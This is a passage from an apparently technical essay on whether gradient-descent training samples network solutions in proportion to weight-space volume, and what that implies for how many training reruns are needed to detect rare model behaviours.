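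| Chance that 3 runs miss it | 0.1% | 73% |

At a low enough temperature, the Boltzmann distribution would put 90 per cent of the probability on the wide floor. Guessing weights at random until a guess has zero loss would also end there 90 per cent of the time. Gradient descent would end there only 10 per cent of the time, because most starting points lie on the long slope that leads to the other floor.

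Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, split such odds into two factors. For two low-loss regions $A$ and $B$,

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{V_A}{V_B} \times \frac{\rho_A}{\rho_B} ,$$

where $V$ is the probability that random starting weights already lie in the region, and $\rho$ is the average factor by which training has raised the probability density there. Before training, $\rho$ is 1 everywhere and volume alone sets the odds. In the example, the volume ratio of wide to narrow is 9 and the density ratio is 1/81, so the odds of a run ending on the wide floor are 1 to 9.

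### Behaviours outside the protocol

If a protocol cannot produce a behaviour, $p$ is zero and no number of reruns will reveal it. In the two-weight network, changes to the protocol can easily make a behaviour rare or impossible. With starting weights of variance 1, about 1.7 per cent of runs output 3 or more for the input $(1, -1)$, so researchers would need about 175 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. Halving the scale of the starting weights reduces the share to about one run in 90,000. With a penalty on large weights and enough training, every run outputs 0.

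Zambon and colleagues found a region of good solutions that their gradient descent did not reach. Near the limit of what the network could fit, the runs ended on what they call spikes of the low-loss region, with similarities of about 0.6 to one another. Winding paths connected the spikes to a compact central region where the loss was lower. To reach it, the researchers had to couple several copies of the network and gradually pull them together, and the central points they found had a similarity of about 0.9. Repeating gradient descent alone would not have revealed this region. Because the labels were random, the experiment cannot show whether central solutions would behave differently on new inputs.

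Changes to the order or content of early training, or further training of the finished model, raise the same problem in realistic networks.

### The case for sampling by volume

Some researchers think the two-floor example is misleading. Their volume hypothesis holds that training real networks reaches solutions roughly in proportion to the volume of weight space they occupy. Researchers first proposed it to explain why large networks generalize. A large network could fit its training data in countless ways, most of them useless on new inputs, but the useful ways may take up far more of weight space.

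A direct test is to remove the training. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues drew random weights repeatedly until a network classified all its training examples correctly. With few examples, these networks were about as accurate on new inputs as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020). They compared how often individual functions occurred, where a function is the full list of answers a network gives on a test set. In their main experiment, they used 10,000 images to train a network with two hidden layers to tell odd digits from even ones. They repeated the training a million times, stopping each run as soon as the network fitted the data, and recorded its answers to 100 test images.

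There are about $10^{30}$ possible lists of answers, yet a few tens of them accounted for 90 per cent of the runs. Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process, an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks, to estimate how often random weights that fit the data would give each list. The same few tens of lists dominated, and the two estimates of each one's probability typically agreed within a factor of ten. The lists that both methods found made up 97.7 per cent of the training runs and 99.96 per cent of the random samples.

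Mingard and colleagues argue that gradient descent should agree with random guessing because the volumes of different regions of weight space differ so much that the differences outweigh everything else. If one region is 1 per cent wider than another in each of a million directions, its volume is about $10^{4321}$ times as large. A region that much larger will probably also attract more of the starting weights. For a trained Pythia model with 31 million weights, Scherlis and Belrose estimate that random weights would reproduce its behaviour about once in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ attempts.

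Scherlis and Belrose also measured the volume around an image network deliberately trained to fit its training data but do badly on a separate set of images. The region of similar behaviour around this network was smaller than the region around a normal network, as the volume hypothesis predicts. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, studied a small network that learned to separate points on a spiral, and concluded that badly overfitted solutions exist but take up too little volume to be a likely result. Neither experiment tested whether the frequency of an outcome among training runs is proportional to its volume.

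### The case against

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated Chiang and colleagues' comparison and traced the agreement to a poor choice of starting weights. They fitted 2,000 networks to 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, trained networks classified 83.6 per cent of new images correctly, and networks with randomly guessed weights classified 82.8 per cent correctly. With starting weights scaled in the usual way, the trained networks reached 96.3 per cent, while the guessed networks did no better than before.

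Large starting weights produce large outputs, so once the network classifies every training image correctly, the loss is already low, the gradients are tiny, and training nearly stops at the first solution it reaches. The scale of the starting weights can therefore change which solutions a set of runs samples. Scale does not affect the share of random guesses that produce each classification, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number in these networks does not change which class scores highest.

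Peleg and Hein also found that wider networks generalized better when trained but not when guessed, so the benefit of width came from the training. Deeper networks generalized worse in both cases. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorization, a simple model of a network, guessing generalizes worse as width increases and better as depth increases. The two results differ on depth, whose effect may depend on the task, but guessing did not benefit from width in either.

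Theory gives little reason to expect exact agreement. An ideal sampler would pick each minimum with probability proportional to its evidence, which is higher when the minimum fits the data well and has a large volume around it. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), stochastic gradient descent would behave like such a sampler if its noise were constant and equally strong in all directions. Real gradient noise is not constant, and its strength differs by direction. In the experiments of *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning* (2018), stochastic gradient descent ended in minima of larger volume than gradient descent with uniform noise or with none, so the kind of noise affects which minima training tends to reach.

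Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which probability depends only on the loss and the starting distribution, is likely false. In their simplest example, a bowl-shaped loss, training concentrates probability exponentially faster along steep directions than along shallow ones, so density ratios can become as extreme as volume ratios. They defend a weaker version in which training is fair between separate regions but not within each one.

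### More data, smaller gap

The two sides had tested different amounts of data. Guessing is feasible only for tiny training sets, because a network that answered yes-or-no questions at random would fit 32 examples about once in four billion attempts. Yang, Zhang and colleagues had estimated volumes by simulation for much larger training sets, and found in many cases that typical solutions generalized as well as trained networks or better. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) set out to cover the range between in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*.

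They used networks of about 76,000 or 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, and estimated $g(A, Q)$, the number of weight settings with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. Like the simulation that Zhang and colleagues used to study grokking, their program steers away from combinations it has already visited. It flips a few weights at a time and accepts the change with probability

$$\min\left( 1,\; \frac{g(A, Q)}{g(A', Q')} \right) ,$$

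where $A'$ and $Q'$ are the new accuracies. At every step it multiplies its estimate of $g$ for the current pair by a factor that shrinks towards 1 as the calculation proceeds. The program can thus measure sets of solutions that guessing would never hit, though the longest calculation took almost four weeks.

For the simplest of their three networks, trained on handwritten digits, the typical perfect fit compared with stochastic gradient descent as follows.

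| Training images | Test accuracy of a typical perfect fit | Test accuracy after training | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 27.4 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 11.7 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 6.7 |

The gap also shrank for the other networks and for pictures of clothing as the number of images rose from 30 to 600, although in the deeper network it widened slightly between 300 and 600 on both kinds of image. At 600 images, stochastic gradient descent still led by 6.7 to 11.7 points in every case. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training method matters most when data are scarce and that volume matters more as data accumulate. It is unknown whether the gap would close with more data, and networks with continuous weights could behave differently.

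Volume appears to be a good first guess for simple tasks with plenty of clean data. When Mingard and colleagues replaced 20 per cent of the training labels with random ones, the functions found by both random sampling and training made up 99.3 per cent of the random samples but only 24.3 per cent of the training runs. The other three quarters of the runs ended in functions that the sampling did not find.

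### What volume sampling would mean for reruns

If the volume hypothesis held exactly, a set of reruns would be a fair sample of all the solutions that fit the data. If a behaviour appeared in none of 100 runs, we could be 95 per cent confident that it occupied less than 3 per cent of the low-loss volume. Researchers could then use volume calculations to look for behaviours too rare to show up in any practical number of reruns. Small changes in the training procedure would also matter little.

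Rare behaviours would still be hard to see, because the formula for missed behaviours applies to any independent sample. But a behaviour can be common even if each solution that shows it is rare. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that individual minima can be small and still belong to a class with a large total volume.

The evidence is also weakest for the behaviours that matter most here. Most comparisons use average accuracy, but networks with equal accuracy can behave differently. Mingard and colleagues compared individual functions, but they could measure training frequencies only for functions common enough to turn up, and they call the extension to poor ones a conjecture. Even in their best-matched experiment, 2.3 per cent of the runs gave lists of answers that never appeared among a million random samples. If a safety researcher is looking for a behaviour that occurs in one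 run in fifty, every instance could fall within that 2.3 per cent.

Scherlis and Belrose suggest a more direct approach, estimating how large a region of starting weights leads to a given final behaviour. This is almost exactly the probability that a rerun produces that behaviour, so researchers would not have to assume that volume is a good substitute.

### The cost of repeating pretraining

*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* describes ten independent runs of a 7-billion-weight model. Each run covered 210 billion tokens in 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds, which is about two and a half days on 256 graphics processors. At that rate, the 29 runs needed for a behaviour with $p = 0.1$ would occupy the same machines for 72 days, and the 299 runs needed for $p = 0.01$ would take two years.

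Those runs were meant to measure how much benchmark scores vary, and ten were enough for that. On a test of common-sense sentence completion with about 10,000 questions, the standard deviation between seeds was only 0.21 percentage points. A few runs are enough to estimate an average because every run contributes to it, but they can miss a rare behaviour entirely. The ten runs also used the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights, so they sampled a narrower distribution than reruns with every seed changed.

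### Cheaper substitutes

Researchers can save most of this cost by repeating only part of the training, but every copy then shares whatever they did not repeat.

| Substitute | What chance can change | What all the copies share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating only fine-tuning | Order of the fine-tuning data, any new layers | The pretraining run |
| Branching late in pretraining | Order of the remaining data, hardware effects | Everything learned before the branch |
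| Shorter runs or smaller models | Every random choice | A protocol different from the real one |

Repeating fine-tuning works well for sampling behaviour that depends on fine-tuning. McCoy and colleagues found large differences on misleading sentences among 100 fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model. But suppose a tenth of pretraining runs lead to some behaviour regardless of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the models from three pretraining runs 100 times each gives 300 finished models, but the chance that none shows the behaviour is still 73 per cent, the same as with one finished model per run. If fine-tuning alone determined the behaviour, and a tenth of fine-tuning runs led to it, at least one of the 300 models would almost certainly show it. In the refusal study, models from one pretraining run had nearly identical profiles, which is closer to the case where pretraining determines the behaviour.

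Late branching has a similar trade-off. If $n$ copies share the first part of training, a fraction $s$ of the whole, the total cost in units of one full run is

$$C = s + n(1 - s) .$$

Twenty-nine copies that branch after 90 per cent of training use as much compute as 3.8 full runs. In Kwok and colleagues' small image network, however, sensitivity to tiny changes had already dropped sharply after 0.5 per cent of training. Branching at that point would use as much compute as 28.9 full runs, which saves almost nothing over 29 separate runs. Copies that branch much later would probably stay in one basin and show only the variety within it. Large language models may remain sensitive for a longer or shorter part of training, so researchers would have to measure this before choosing a branching point.

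Shorter runs redraw every random choice, but they can stop before a behaviour appears. After 210 billion tokens, the ten models still scored no better than chance on the standard format of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When the same researchers trained a 13-billion-weight model for longer, its score jumped at around 800 billion tokens, so no number of reruns stopped at 210 billion would have shown the jump.
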